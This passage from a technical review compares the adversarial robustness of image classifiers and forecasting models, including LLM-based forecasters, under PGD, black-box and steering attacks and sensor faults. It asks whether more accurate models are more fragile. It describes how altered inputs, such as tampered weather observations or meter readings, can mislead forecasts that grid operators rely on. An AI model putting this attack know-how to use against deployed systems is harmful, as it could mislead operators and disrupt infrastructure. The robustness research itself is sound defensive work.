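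Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, found a similar result using PGD. At a perturbation size of 0.3/255, ViT-B/16 still got 36.4% of its answers right, while ResNet-50 got 13.7% right. Pretraining explains little of this gap, because a ViT-B/16 trained only on the standard ImageNet data got 31.7% right. At 1/255, the three models got between 0.5% and 3.2% right. Aldahdooh and colleagues also found transformers more robust that year.

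Benz and colleagues noticed that some transformers looked worse than the CNNs at their smallest attack budget, 0.1/255. For a ViT-L/16 trained on standard ImageNet data, the gap with ResNet-50 comes from lower accuracy before the attack and does not show that the transformer was easier to attack. Their attack success rate counts every wrong answer, including those the model gave before the attack. On the images they used, the attack reduced the ViT-L/16's accuracy from 79.2% to 55.1% and ResNet-50's from 93.0% to 64.2%, so each model lost about 30% of its starting accuracy.

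### Checks that do not rely on the model's gradients

Black-box attacks can help show whether gradient masking made the transformers look robust. Benz and colleagues used the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. On 100 images, the average final $\ell_2$ distance from the original was 3.98 for ViT-B/16 and 1.74 for ResNet-50. These distances are several times larger than those from the white-box attacks, so they are poor estimates of the true minimum. But the difference between the models is in the same direction as in the PGD results, which makes gradient masking an unlikely explanation for the whole difference.

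Benz and colleagues also tested attacks built on a substitute model. With a budget of 16/255, images built on ResNet-50 misled ViT-B/16 in 17.7% of cases, and images built on ViT-B/16 misled ResNet-50 in 31.7%. But images built on ViT-L/16 misled ViT-B/16 in 90.9% of cases, so much of the transformers' protection in this test depends on the attacker choosing a CNN as the substitute. Su and colleagues had already found that most altered images transfer only within a family of CNNs, although those built on VGG networks transferred well to all the other CNNs.

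Shao and colleagues also computed guarantees that hold against any attack within a given $\ell_2$ distance. Their method, denoised randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, cleans each copy with a denoising network before classifying it, and picks the most common class. If that class leads by a large enough margin, no change to the image with an $\ell_2$ norm below a calculable radius can alter the prediction. At a radius of 0.5, the method certified correct predictions for 39.7% of images with ViT-S/16 and 26.8% with a ResNet-50.

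Most of that gap was present before any attack. On noisy images that the denoiser had cleaned, ViT-S/16 was right 64.8% of the time and ResNet-50 47.8%. At a radius of 0.5, the transformer kept 61% of this accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 56%. The guarantee covers the whole procedure of noise, denoiser and vote, not the classifier alone. The result shows that the transformer works better inside this defence, but it is weak evidence that the transformer itself is harder to attack.

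### What matching the models changes

The released models differ in much more than attention. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) criticized earlier studies for comparing small CNNs with much larger transformers that were trained differently. They instead compared the transformer DeiT-S, which has about 22 million parameters, with the CNN ResNet-50, which has about 25 million. After 100 passes through ImageNet, DeiT-S had a clean accuracy of 76.8% and ResNet-50 had 76.9%.

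In tests by Bai and colleagues, AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001 reduced DeiT-S to 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 to 17.8%. At 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, both fell to 0%. Shao and colleagues, also using a budget of 0.001, measured 43.1% for a released DeiT-S and 13.2% for ResNet50-32x4d, a gap of about 30 points rather than four. The two studies used different images and slightly different networks, but most of the change in the gap comes from the transformer's lower score in Bai and colleagues' tests. The released DeiT-S had also learned from a CNN "teacher", whereas Bai and colleagues used no teacher, cut the standard training schedule from 300 passes to 100 and dropped some of the augmentation. This suggests that how developers train a transformer can affect its robustness more than the choice between a transformer and a CNN.

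The difference disappeared completely only after Bai and colleagues adversarially trained both models and changed ResNet-50's activation function, the simple nonlinear function that a network applies to the values passing through it. With a budget of 4/255 for both training and AutoAttack, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 35.5% and the standard ResNet-50 had 26.4%. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. Replacing ReLU with GELU, the smooth alternative that transformers use, raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy to 35.5% and its clean accuracy from 66.8% to 67.4%.

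The experiment shows that a CNN without any attention can match a transformer of the same size. It does not prove that transformers have no advantage once the training recipes match, as people sometimes claim, because the researchers could not give both networks the same recipe. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser, and DeiT-S lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points of robust accuracy with the CNN's recipe. The researchers closed the gap by changing the activation function, which is part of the architecture rather than the training recipe. In the comparison without adversarial training, the two models still differed in optimiser and augmentation, so either could explain the remaining gap of four points. A later section covers the researchers' similar result for attacks with small visible patches.

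Shao and colleagues chose not to use a common training recipe and tested each network as its designers had tuned it, so their results cannot separate the effect of attention from the effects of data and training.

### Coarse patterns and fine detail

The most developed explanation of the difference is that the networks rely on different kinds of visual patterns. An image can be represented as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. If CNNs depend more on fine detail, attacks that add fine, noise-like patterns should harm them more.

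Shao and colleagues tested this by filtering the changes that PGD had produced. They split each change into frequencies, kept only the lowest or only the highest, and added what remained to the original image. These are the resulting accuracies in per cent, with a budget of 0.01 before filtering:

| Model | Clean | Low frequencies kept | High frequencies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
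| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 |

The high-frequency part of the adversarial perturbation nearly eliminates the accuracy of ResNet50-32x4d but does much less harm to the plain transformers. Feeding ResNet features into a transformer makes it vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations too. Shao and colleagues suggest that the added module raises clean accuracy by picking up edges and fine patterns that often accompany a class in the training data but are easy for an attacker to disturb. Benz and colleagues found that the most robust transformers tended to rely on lower frequencies.

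The low-frequency filter is more severe than the high-frequency filter. It keeps 32 by 32 of the 224 by 224 components, or about 2%, while the high-frequency filter keeps 192 by 192, or about 73%. Comparing models within a column is therefore safer than comparing the columns. In the low-frequency column, ViT-L/16 loses 29 points and ResNet50-32x4d loses 19, so the large transformer is more fragile when the change is coarse.

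Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) followed up this possibility in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*. They suspected that standard attacks favour transformers because changing pixels one by one mostly adds high-frequency noise. The Fourier transform describes each wave in an image by its magnitude, or strength, and its phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Their attack could alter pixels, magnitudes or phases, and they used it on two ResNets, two ViTs, DeiT-S and Swin-B.

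The pixel attack was the strongest against the ResNets, while the phase attack was the strongest against the ViTs and Swin-B. The phase attack put most of its distortion into high frequencies against ResNet-50 and into low frequencies against transformers. Limiting the attack to the highest frequencies made it more effective against ResNet-50 but much less effective against ViT-B.

The ranking also depended on how much the attacks changed the image. Kim and colleagues measured this with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale in decibels on which higher values mean smaller changes. A ratio of 50 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 0.003 per pixel value, and 40 decibels to 0.01. When changes were large enough for most attacks to succeed, transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets against pixel attacks but more vulnerable to magnitude and phase attacks. For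 smaller changes, with ratios above about 45 to 50 decibels, the ResNets were more vulnerable than every transformer to pixel attacks, and the ViTs and DeiT-S were about as robust as the ResNets to magnitude and phase attacks. A budget of 0.001 per pixel value falls in this range, since it corresponds to at least 60 decibels. The best results for transformers in the earlier studies therefore come from pixel attacks with small budgets, the conditions that favor transformers most.

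Training also affects which frequencies a network relies on. DeiT-S, which had learned from a CNN teacher, was most vulnerable to the pixel attack, like the ResNets. A version trained without the teacher was most vulnerable to the phase attack, like the other transformers. Both versions have the same architecture, so self-attention alone cannot determine this reliance. The frequency account explains quite well why a given attack harms one trained network more than another, but it does not show that either type of architecture is more robust in general.

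### Current image models

The disagreement had not ended by June 2025, when *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) still described the literature on transformers and CNNs as contradictory. But researchers now have many more models to compare, including the 326 that Hesse and colleagues attacked with FGSM and PGD. These are seven well-known models or high scorers from their study, with the share of its clean accuracy that each one kept:

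| Model | Type | Clean accuracy | Share kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CNN | 76% | 3% |
| ViT-b/16 | Transformer | 81% | 18% |
| DINOv2-B-reg | Transformer | 85% | 12% |
| EfficientNet-B6 | CNN | 86% | 25% |
| SwinV2-b | Transformer | 86% | 26% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | CNN | 87% | 28% |
| EVA02-B/14 | Transformer | 88% | 21% |

The table overstates how well accuracy and robustness go together, because several of its models are there for doing well on a combined score that includes both. The full set of 326 models is better evidence, and across it Hesse and colleagues found a statistically significant positive rank correlation between clean accuracy and the share of it kept under attack. Two things should have lowered this correlation. Calculating the share means dividing by clean accuracy, which counts against accurate models, and the set includes adversarially trained models,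 which combine lower clean accuracy with high robustness.

The newer models also don't fit the line from 2018. Extended to a clean accuracy of 88%, that line gives a required change of about 0.0005, and at 88.2% it reaches zero, which would mean that a correctly classified image needs no change to be misclassified. EVA02-B/14 has a clean accuracy of 88% and keeps 21% of that accuracy under attack, compared with 3% for the much less accurate ResNet50. The attacks differ from those of Su and colleagues, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but nothing suggests that robustness vanishes as accuracy approaches 88%.

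Hesse and colleagues compared groups of transformers and CNNs with the same average clean accuracy, 81%, and closely matched sizes. Under attack, the transformers kept an average of 20% of their clean accuracy and the CNNs 11%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Training made a larger difference. For 19 architectures, they compared standard versions with versions that other researchers had trained for 600 passes through the training data, using a newer recipe with more augmentation and a different objective. Average clean accuracy was almost the same, at 79% and 80%, but the share kept under attack rose from 12% to 47%. Neither recipe included adversarial inputs.

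These differences depend on fairly mild attacks. Under AutoAttack, nearly all the models without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy, and the average share of accuracy kept across all models dropped from 20% to 4%. Accuracy and robustness remained positively correlated, but a strong attacker can defeat most of the models almost completely.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports a smaller experiment that avoids some of the differences in training by using one procedure to train four CNNs on a 100-class version of ImageNet. DenseNet-161 had the highest accuracy both on clean images (83.3%) and under attack (57.5%). VGG-16 had the second-highest clean accuracy (82.5%) but the lowest accuracy under attack (41.4%). ResNet-50 reached 45.9% under attack despite a lower clean accuracy of 79.0%. The ranking claim therefore holds for one pair of these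 models but not for another.

On this evidence, the ranking claim does not hold as a general rule for image classifiers. The relation between accuracy and robustness is negative along the 2018 frontier, close to zero across the 20 models of Shao and colleagues, and positive across the 326 newer ones. The evidence does support a narrower claim, that some ways of raising accuracy, such as feeding ResNet features into a transformer, can lower robustness.

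None of these comparisons tests the incompatibility claim, which needs a proof. The experiment by Bai and colleagues supports the claim that gaining robustness lowers accuracy, but only for two networks. Adversarial training reduced the clean accuracy of both DeiT-S and ResNet-50 by about ten points. A later section examines this loss across many more models. Results with adversarial training also disagree about which architecture is more robust. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit with its own benchmark, reports that an adversarially trained ViT-S/16 beats ResNet-50 by 4.3 points in robust accuracy at 4/255. But in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), the CNN ConvNeXt-L reaches 60.1% at that budget and the transformer ViT-B/16 reaches 49.7%, though the CNN is more than twice the transformer's size.

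## Forecasting models under deliberately crafted perturbations

Attack studies on forecasting are much smaller than those on images. Zhang and colleagues attacked six time-series foundation models. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attacked eight forecasters, six of which they class as language models. Other researchers have compared two models or attacked a single one. Together, these studies leave little doubt that forecasters are vulnerable, but only the first two compare enough models to test whether the more accurate ones are more vulnerable.

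### Six foundation models under two attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS as their developers had released them. All six use attention, but they differ in most other ways. TimesFM, TimeMoE and Chronos build a forecast piece by piece, using each piece as input for the next, while the other three produce the whole forecast at once. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into bins and predict a bin instead of a number.

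The eight datasets come from GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark, and cover road traffic, cloud computing, electricity use, electrical transformer temperatures, sales, weather, solar power and US births. In the main tests, each model received 128 past values and forecast up to the next 48. Error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values, so an error of 0.1 means forecasts miss on average by 10% of the typical value.

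The researchers let the attacker change 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the input values, each by at most 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the variance of the input, and averaged the results over all 16 combinations. When the attacker could change only some of the values, the researchers chose the most recent ones, because the forecasts were usually most sensitive to those. Some of the changes are large, although the researchers describe them as subtle. In a series with a variance of 1, the highest limits let the attacker move every value by a full standard deviation, which an operator could probably see on a chart. That is more than six times the 0.15 that Heinrich and colleagues allowed for wind speeds.

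The white-box attack was PGD, and the main black-box attack was SimBA, a gradient-free search. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into bins, which blocks the gradients that PGD needs, so they were tested only against black-box attacks. The table below shows averages over the eight datasets. Its last column estimates the error under SimBA from the clean error and the relative rise in error on each dataset.

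| Model | Clean error | Rise under PGD | Rise under SimBA | Estimated error under SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.34 | 3,305% | 224% | 1.17 |
| UniTS | 0.36 | 47% | 7% | 0.41 |
| Chronos | 0.39 | not tested | 43% | 0.53 |
| TimeMoE | 0.40 | 31% | 77% | 0.67 |
| Moirai | 0.47 | 92% | 40% | 0.66 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.59 | not tested | 135% | 1.40 |

TimesFM was far more vulnerable than the other models. PGD multiplied its error by about 16 on the cloud-computing data and by about 50 on the solar data. The solar result implies an average error of roughly 18 times the typical true value. A grid operator would be unlikely to rely on such a forecast, so an attack this successful might be easy to notice.

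UniTS was more robust than the other models. Its error barely changed under SimBA, but PGD, a white-box attack, raised it by 146% on the sales data and by only 6% on US births.

Of the four models tested with PGD, UniTS is the most robust when each model is judged by whichever attack, PGD or SimBA, raised its error more on each dataset. By this measure, error rose by an average of 47% for UniTS, 77% for TimeMoE, 92% for Moirai and 3,305% for TimesFM. TimeMoE appears the most robust under PGD alone, but SimBA raised its error more than PGD did, which is the sign of gradient masking described earlier.

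Even the 77% for TimeMoE is probably too low. On the three models whose gradients seem usable, SimBA is much weaker than PGD. It achieved 43% of PGD's average rise against Moirai, 14% against UniTS and 7% against TimesFM. An attack that got around the masking in TimeMoE, Chronos or TabPFN-TS might therefore do far more harm than SimBA. A third attack, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, did less damage than SimBA, but the researchers limited it to 500 queries. Each gradient estimate across all 128 input values takes 256 queries, so the attack could not complete two.

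Testing with PGD can also understate how vulnerable other kinds of forecasting models are. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) examines models that carry a hidden state through time, as recurrent networks do. Attacks that used no knowledge of the model caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size.

### Clean and attacked rankings

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models are often more vulnerable. TimesFM, for example, has the lowest average clean error and by far the largest relative increase in error under attack. Dividing by a low clean error cannot explain the size of this increase, because UniTS has almost the same clean error and a far smaller increase.

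The other models do not fit the pattern. UniTS has the second-lowest clean error, yet SimBA affected it least, and its estimated error under SimBA is the lowest on all eight datasets. TabPFN-TS is the least accurate model and the second most affected. The researchers suspect that it generalises poorly to altered inputs because its underlying model was not built for time series. Across the six models, the rank correlation between clean error and the relative rise in error under SimBA is about zero (−0.03), even though relative measures tend to make accurate models look fragile.

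With six models, one unusual case can easily create or hide a trend. The clean errors for Moirai and TabPFN-TS are also suspect, because in the published table each model's mean absolute error equals its root mean squared error on every dataset. The two measures are equal only if every individual error has the same size, so at least one column is probably wrong. Zhang and colleagues rank Moirai second for clean accuracy, whereas the averages above put it fifth. Moving it to second changes the correlation only to 0.09.

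The results therefore support the ranking claim for TimesFM against the other five models, but they don't show that it holds for foundation models in general. TimesFM is exceptionally sensitive to PGD, and the experiment does not show that its accuracy is the reason.

### Steering a forecast towards a chosen shape

A forecast that is wrong but plausible may be more dangerous than one that is wildly wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried to move each forecast towards a target, such as its mirror image, half or double its values, or a version with a steady upward drift. They measured how much the attack closed the gap between the clean forecast and the target.

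With these whole-forecast targets, PGD closed 58% to 80% of the distance for TimesFM and 32% to 64% for Moirai. For TimeMoE, PGD closed at most 23% and sometimes moved the forecast further from the target, while SimBA closed 38% to 60%. An assessment based on PGD alone would again have missed most of TimeMoE's vulnerability. Chronos was difficult to steer with SimBA, which never closed more than 6% of the distance. UniTS was also difficult to steer, except that PGD closed 45% of the distance to the mirror image.

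The attacks usually failed when the target changed only part of the forecast. In several of these tests, UniTS's forecast ended up more than five times as far from the target as it started. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models smooth over local changes, which makes it hard to shift one part of a forecast without disturbing the rest. That may be true, but these scores are poor evidence of robustness. An attacker can always keep the original distance by leaving the input unchanged, so a search that ends much further away has not found the best change. A better search might have moved the forecast closer to the target.

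### Context length and model size

Longer inputs made the foundation models more accurate on clean data but more vulnerable to PGD attacks. When the attacker could change half of the input values, extending the input from 128 to 512 values raised the forecasting error more than sevenfold.

However, this test changed both the input length and the number of values the attacker could alter. The attacker could alter half of the input, which is 64 values at length 128 and 256 at length 512. The result is relevant when an attacker is expected to control a fixed share of the data. It does not show that a longer input is more dangerous when the attacker can reach only a fixed number of readings, such as those from the last hour. A test that allowed 64 changes at both lengths would show whether it is.

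Larger versions of the same model were generally more vulnerable to PGD, but size had no consistent effect under SimBA. The exception under PGD was TimesFM, whose 200-million-parameter version was more vulnerable than its 500-million-parameter version. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger version's poor accuracy on clean data. That explanation is partly about how vulnerability was measured, because the same increase in error counts as a smaller relative degradation when a model's clean error is large.

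The same issue affects their comparison of short and long forecasts. PGD usually degraded short forecasts more in relative terms, but the researchers point out that long forecasts have larger clean errors. The models also received 256 past values for long forecasts and 128 for short ones, so forecast length was not the only difference.

### Forecasters built on language models

Liu and colleagues studied three ways of forecasting with large pretrained models. LLMTime writes a series as a string of numbers and has a general language model continue it. The researchers ran it with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. Time-LLM converts the series into a form that a language model, here GPT-2, can process. TimeGPT is a foundation model trained from the start on time series, so it is not a language model in the usual sense, although the researchers group it with the others. They compared these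 six forecasters with iTransformer and TimesNet, two smaller networks that they trained on each dataset.

Each model received 96 past values and predicted the next 48. The black-box attack changed each input value by at most 2% of the dataset's mean to push the forecast towards random noise. The following table gives the relative rise in mean absolute error, calculated from the published errors. ETTh1 and ETTh2 contain temperature and load readings from electricity transformers.

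| Forecaster | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | Istanbul traffic | Weather | Exchange rates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime, GPT-3.5 | 17% | 10% | 27% | 24% | 53% | 26% |
| LLMTime, GPT-4 | 15% | 22% | 56% | 27% | 31% | 30% |
| LLMTime, Llama 2 | 3% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 28% | 12% |
| LLMTime, Mistral | 8% | 13% | 25% | 9% | 11% | 13% |
| Time-LLM, GPT-2 | 23% | 22% | 31% | 53% | 36% | 33% |
| TimeGPT | 3% | 5% | 1% | 65% | 51% | 25% |
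| iTransformer | 4% | 4% | 4% | 23% | 18% | 10% |
| TimesNet | 5% | 2% | 2% | 7% | 5% | 4% |

Liu and colleagues report that LLMTime with GPT-4 and TimeGPT lost more accuracy than iTransformer and TimesNet on every dataset. The published errors support this for GPT-4, as well as for GPT-3.5 and Time-LLM. TimeGPT degraded more than both smaller networks on only three of the five datasets, and on the Istanbul traffic data it degraded the least of the eight forecasters. Its high average loss of accuracy comes almost entirely from the weather and exchange-rate datasets. Llama 2 and Mistral also degraded more than both smaller networks on three datasets each.

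The attack did more harm than random noise of the same size in 37 of the 40 combinations of forecaster and dataset, but small differences in the table may be due to chance. Adding random noise to the ETTh2 inputs reduced GPT-3.5's error by 8%, which suggests its results vary by about that much for reasons unrelated to the attack.

This study provides the best evidence in forecasting for the ranking claim. On ETTh2, Istanbul traffic and exchange rates, the forecaster with the lowest clean error also had the largest relative rise in error under attack. On the weather data, it had the second-largest. On all four datasets, the forecaster that was most accurate on clean data no longer had the lowest error under attack, so the reversal does not depend on dividing by clean error. On the traffic data, GPT-4's error rose from 0.779 to 1.214 under attack, while iTransformer's rose from 0.995 to 1.034.

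The pattern is much weaker below first place. The rank correlation between clean error and error under attack is positive on all five datasets, ranging from 0.21 on Istanbul traffic to 0.81 on ETTh1. Forecasters that were more accurate on clean data were therefore usually more accurate under attack too, as expected when the changes to the input are small. Picking the most accurate forecaster also favours one that was lucky on the clean data, and that luck need not hold once the inputs change.

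The forecasters also differed in their training. Liu and colleagues trained iTransformer and TimesNet on the training part of each dataset, fine-tuned Time-LLM on 10% of each dataset, and gave LLMTime and TimeGPT no training on it. This difference could account for some of the smaller networks' stability, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since Time-LLM was fine-tuned on each dataset and still had the largest average rise.

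The size of the budget depends on the units of the data. For a temperature of 17°C, 2% is about a third of a degree, but for the same temperature expressed as 290 kelvin, it is almost six degrees. Adding a constant to a series therefore enlarges the budget without making the series harder to predict. This doesn't affect comparisons between forecasters on the same data, but it makes it hard to tell whether exchange rates are really easier to attack than traffic.

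### What the two studies imply about attention

iTransformer uses attention, as the language models do, but its average rise was only 10%, compared with 25% to 33% for four of the other attention models. At first sight, this is strong evidence that attention alone does not make a forecaster fragile.

But iTransformer turns the whole history of each variable into one token and uses attention to relate the variables to one another. Liu and colleagues tested forecasts of a single variable, so the model had only one token unless it also received calendar information as extra tokens. With one token, the attention weight is always 1, so iTransformer may have worked almost like a network without attention in this test.

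TimesNet had the smallest average rise, at 4%. Liu and colleagues describe it as attention-based too, but it folds a series into a two-dimensional grid according to its main cycles and applies convolutions. So the two forecasters that degraded least on average were the two that made little or no use of attention between time steps. The study does not establish whether attention caused the greater degradation in the others, because the same two networks were also the smallest and the only ones trained fully on each dataset.

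All six models that Zhang and colleagues tested use attention, yet the average rise under SimBA ranged from 7% for UniTS to 224% for TimesFM. Attention alone therefore cannot determine how fragile a forecaster is. It could still make all six somewhat more fragile, but the experiment could not detect that because it included no model without attention. A direct test would replace the attention layers in one forecaster and keep the data, training and model size the same.

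### Wind power with an LSTM and a convolutional network

Heinrich and colleagues attacked two wind-power forecasters. The first was an LSTM that predicted the output of single wind farms in Australia over the next eight hours, using recent output and a wind-speed forecast for the site. The second was a CNN that predicted the wind power of all of Germany from maps of forecast wind speed. The researchers trained both models in the ordinary way and then again with adversarial training, in which every training input was one that PGD had altered. These are the root mean squared errors as a percentage of installed capacity, with a budget of about 0.5 metres per second:

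| Model | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, single wind farms | Ordinary | 12.9% | 15.3% |
| LSTM, single wind farms | Adversarial | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| CNN, all of Germany | Ordinary | 5.2% | 46.2% |
| CNN, all of Germany | Adversarial | 6.2% | 7.8% |

With ordinary training, the CNN has a lower clean error than the LSTM but a far higher error under attack. The LSTM forecasts individual wind farms and the CNN forecasts a national total, so the difference is not clear evidence for the ranking claim. Errors at individual farms partly cancel in the total, which makes it easier to predict with any architecture. The attacker can also change far more inputs to the CNN, which reads five maps of 100 by 85 points, or 42,500 wind speeds, for each hour it predicts. For the LSTM, the attacker could change only the eight hourly wind speeds in the forecast period. Heinrich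 and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the CNN's higher error under attack. The comparison shows that the CNN system is vulnerable, but it cannot show that CNNs are less robust than LSTMs or that accuracy made this one vulnerable.

The CNN's forecasts also changed by far more than the 10% of rated power that the altered wind speeds could justify. Its error rose from 5.2% to 46.2%, so its forecasts must have moved by at least 41% of capacity in root-mean-square terms. Random noise within the same limits had almost no effect on either model.

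The attacker could also make the CNN's forecast follow almost any shape, including a steady rise, a steady fall, a flat line and a zigzag. The LSTM was much harder to steer. In one example, its forecast did not closely match the target until the allowed perturbation was 20 times larger. At that level, the altered wind speeds often had the same shape as the forecast. A sound model should behave this way, because more wind produces more power.

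Adversarial training made the CNN far more robust, with a modest loss of accuracy on clean data. Its error under attack fell by 83%, while its clean error rose by 19%, or about one percentage point. The same training barely helped the LSTM, whose error under attack fell by only 0.31 percentage points while its clean error rose by 0.34.

Whether such training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If an operator wants the lowest average of these errors over attacked and unattacked forecasts, adversarial training is worthwhile for the CNN when attackers alter the inputs to more than about 2.5% of forecasts, because it greatly reduces the error on each attacked forecast. For the LSTM, it is worthwhile only when they alter the inputs to more than half. These figures assume attacks of the strength tested. An operator who fears one disastrous forecast more than many slightly worse ones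 would find the training worthwhile at a lower attack rate.

### Electricity load and the consequences of a wrong forecast

Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, compared an LSTM with a CNN-LSTM, which adds convolutional layers. Both models forecast buildings' electricity use from 72 hours of past data. The attacker could alter only the weather inputs, which grid operators often obtain from outside services.

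PGD raised the error of the CNN-LSTM more than that of the LSTM on six of seven datasets. The exception was a mid-rise apartment building. A second attack, which concentrated on the few weather values that affected the forecast most, produced larger errors than PGD on all seven datasets. On average, it was 2.4 times as strong as PGD against the LSTM and 3.4 times against the CNN-LSTM. Chao and colleagues suggest that convolution may amplify local changes in the input.

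Their comparison lists increases in error without the clean errors, so it shows that the models are vulnerable but not whether the more fragile model was also the more accurate one, as a trade-off would require. The version of the second attack limited to ten values chooses them afresh at every step, so the finished input may contain more than ten changes despite the setting's name. This may partly explain why a supposedly sparse attack did better than PGD.

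The researchers then simulated how the false forecasts would affect a power grid recovering from a blackout. In the simulation, operators restore the network in stages as four small grids, each with its own generators. Planning with attacked forecasts caused restoration to fail in three of the four. In the worst-affected grid, an attack that altered as few as four weather values at a time left 81% of demand without power. In another, the attack left only about 1% without power.

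Forecast error alone does not explain these differences. In the worst-affected grid, the generators absorbed an unexpected 21 kilowatts in the first stage of restoration. In the second stage, a gap of 22 kilowatts, less than 1% of the load, caused failure because by then the model limited how quickly the generators could change their output. A forecaster with a small error under attack can therefore cause serious harm if its users leave no margin. Measures such as relative degradation cannot detect this because they evaluate only the forecast.

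### Altering a live series

Most of these experiments let the attacker give the same reading different false values in different inputs, which is unrealistic because someone who tampers with the actual record can give each reading only one false value. A forecaster usually runs again every hour or every day, and each new input overlaps with the one before it, so a reading from noon on Monday may appear in dozens of successive inputs. As Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, the usual attacks treat each input separately, so they may raise the noon reading in one input and lower it in the next.

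In one study, attacks had to alter each reading in the same way in every input where it appeared. These attacks still substantially reduced the accuracy of four modern forecasters on three datasets. The vulnerability is therefore not just a product of the unrealistic assumption that an attacker can alter the same reading differently in different inputs, although error figures from separate inputs may overstate what an attacker could achieve over a long period.

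The restriction applies to some plausible attacks. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), a study of defences for TimeGPT, TimesFM and Time-LLM in energy forecasting, considers an attacker who corrupts an electricity meter's readings and so misleads decisions in the power market. Each false reading would enter every later forecast that uses that hour. An attacker who instead intercepts the data on its way to the forecaster could in principle change the same reading differently for each forecast, but an operator who stored the inputs could notice the contradictions.

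### Weather observations and vehicle paths

AI weather models start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which depends on measurements from many sources. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, Google's AI weather model, that alters these measurements. The attack changed less than 0.1% of them, roughly what an attacker could do by tampering with one satellite, and kept the changes statistically indistinguishable from natural noise. The altered data made GenCast forecast hurricanes, heat waves and intense rain that were not coming.

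GenCast is a very accurate forecaster, so its vulnerability to this attack is a strong example of the weaker claim that accuracy does not guarantee robustness. Testing the ranking claim would require running the same attack on less accurate weather models and measuring each model's errors before and after.

Prediction models in self-driving cars use the recent movement of nearby vehicles to predict where those vehicles will go next. An attacker can alter this input by driving another vehicle along a carefully chosen path, without access to the car's computer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, made small changes to normal vehicle paths and increased the prediction error by more than 150% in tests with three models and three datasets. In their case studies, the false predictions could lead the self-driving car to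 make unsafe decisions. The overall increase in error shows that the models are vulnerable, but not whether the most accurate of the three was also the most vulnerable.

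## Forecasting models under structured faults and noise

Most bad inputs reach a forecaster without any attacker, because sensors drift, freeze or drop out. Researchers test for this by altering the input according to a scenario, such as a sensor that sticks at its last value for ten hours. They choose when the fault begins, how long it lasts and how large it is. The test measures the typical damage from that kind of fault, whereas an attacker searches for the change that most harms a particular model within a set limit. Gradient masking can't distort the result, because the test doesn't use gradients. But a model that withstands many such faults may still fail under attack.

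### Four faults and 21 forecasters

The broadest of these tests is TS-Fault, from June 2026. Zhao and colleagues ran 21 forecasters on six public datasets: four of readings from electricity transformers, one of electricity consumption and one of weather. Each forecaster received 336 past time steps and predicted the next 96. The benchmark has four kinds of fault:

- A time-warped shock adds a spike, a burst or a brief shift to the series and then moves or stretches it in time, as might happen when a buffer delays a faulty reading.
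- A dependency fracture adds one event to several variables that normally move together, but with the wrong delays, sizes or signs. Each variable still looks plausible on its own.
- A regime change with missing data alters the trend, the seasonal cycle and the noise level partway through the input, and deletes blocks of readings around the change.
- A cascading failure starts with a drifting, saturated, stuck or coarsely rounded sensor. The error spreads to variables that depend on that sensor, and some of their readings drop out too.

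A scoring rule steers the faults towards stretches of the input that lie near a change in behaviour, a peak or a trough, that vary a lot, or that a reference model relies on. Reliance is measured by hiding each stretch in turn and recording how far the reference model's forecast moves. This brings the test a little closer to an attack, but the faults are not tuned to the forecaster under test.

Each of the four faults has five severities, which makes 120 configurations across the six datasets. Each configuration contains 20 pairs of clean and faulted inputs. Only the input changes within a pair, so the forecaster has to predict the same true future from both.

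### The published reversal

Zhao and colleagues ranked 21 forecasting models by mean squared error on clean inputs and by median relative degradation under faults. The more accurate models tended to be less robust, with a rank correlation of −0.544 between clean accuracy and robustness (−1 would mean a complete reversal). A correlation this strong would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

The table shows ten of the forecasters, with ranks in brackets. The ranks for error under faults are calculated from the published averages.

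| Forecaster | Type | Clean error | Mean error under faults | Published robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | Fully connected network | 0.449 (1) | 21.6 (4) | 7 |
| TimesFM | Foundation model | 0.516 (2) | 162.7 (20) | 18 |
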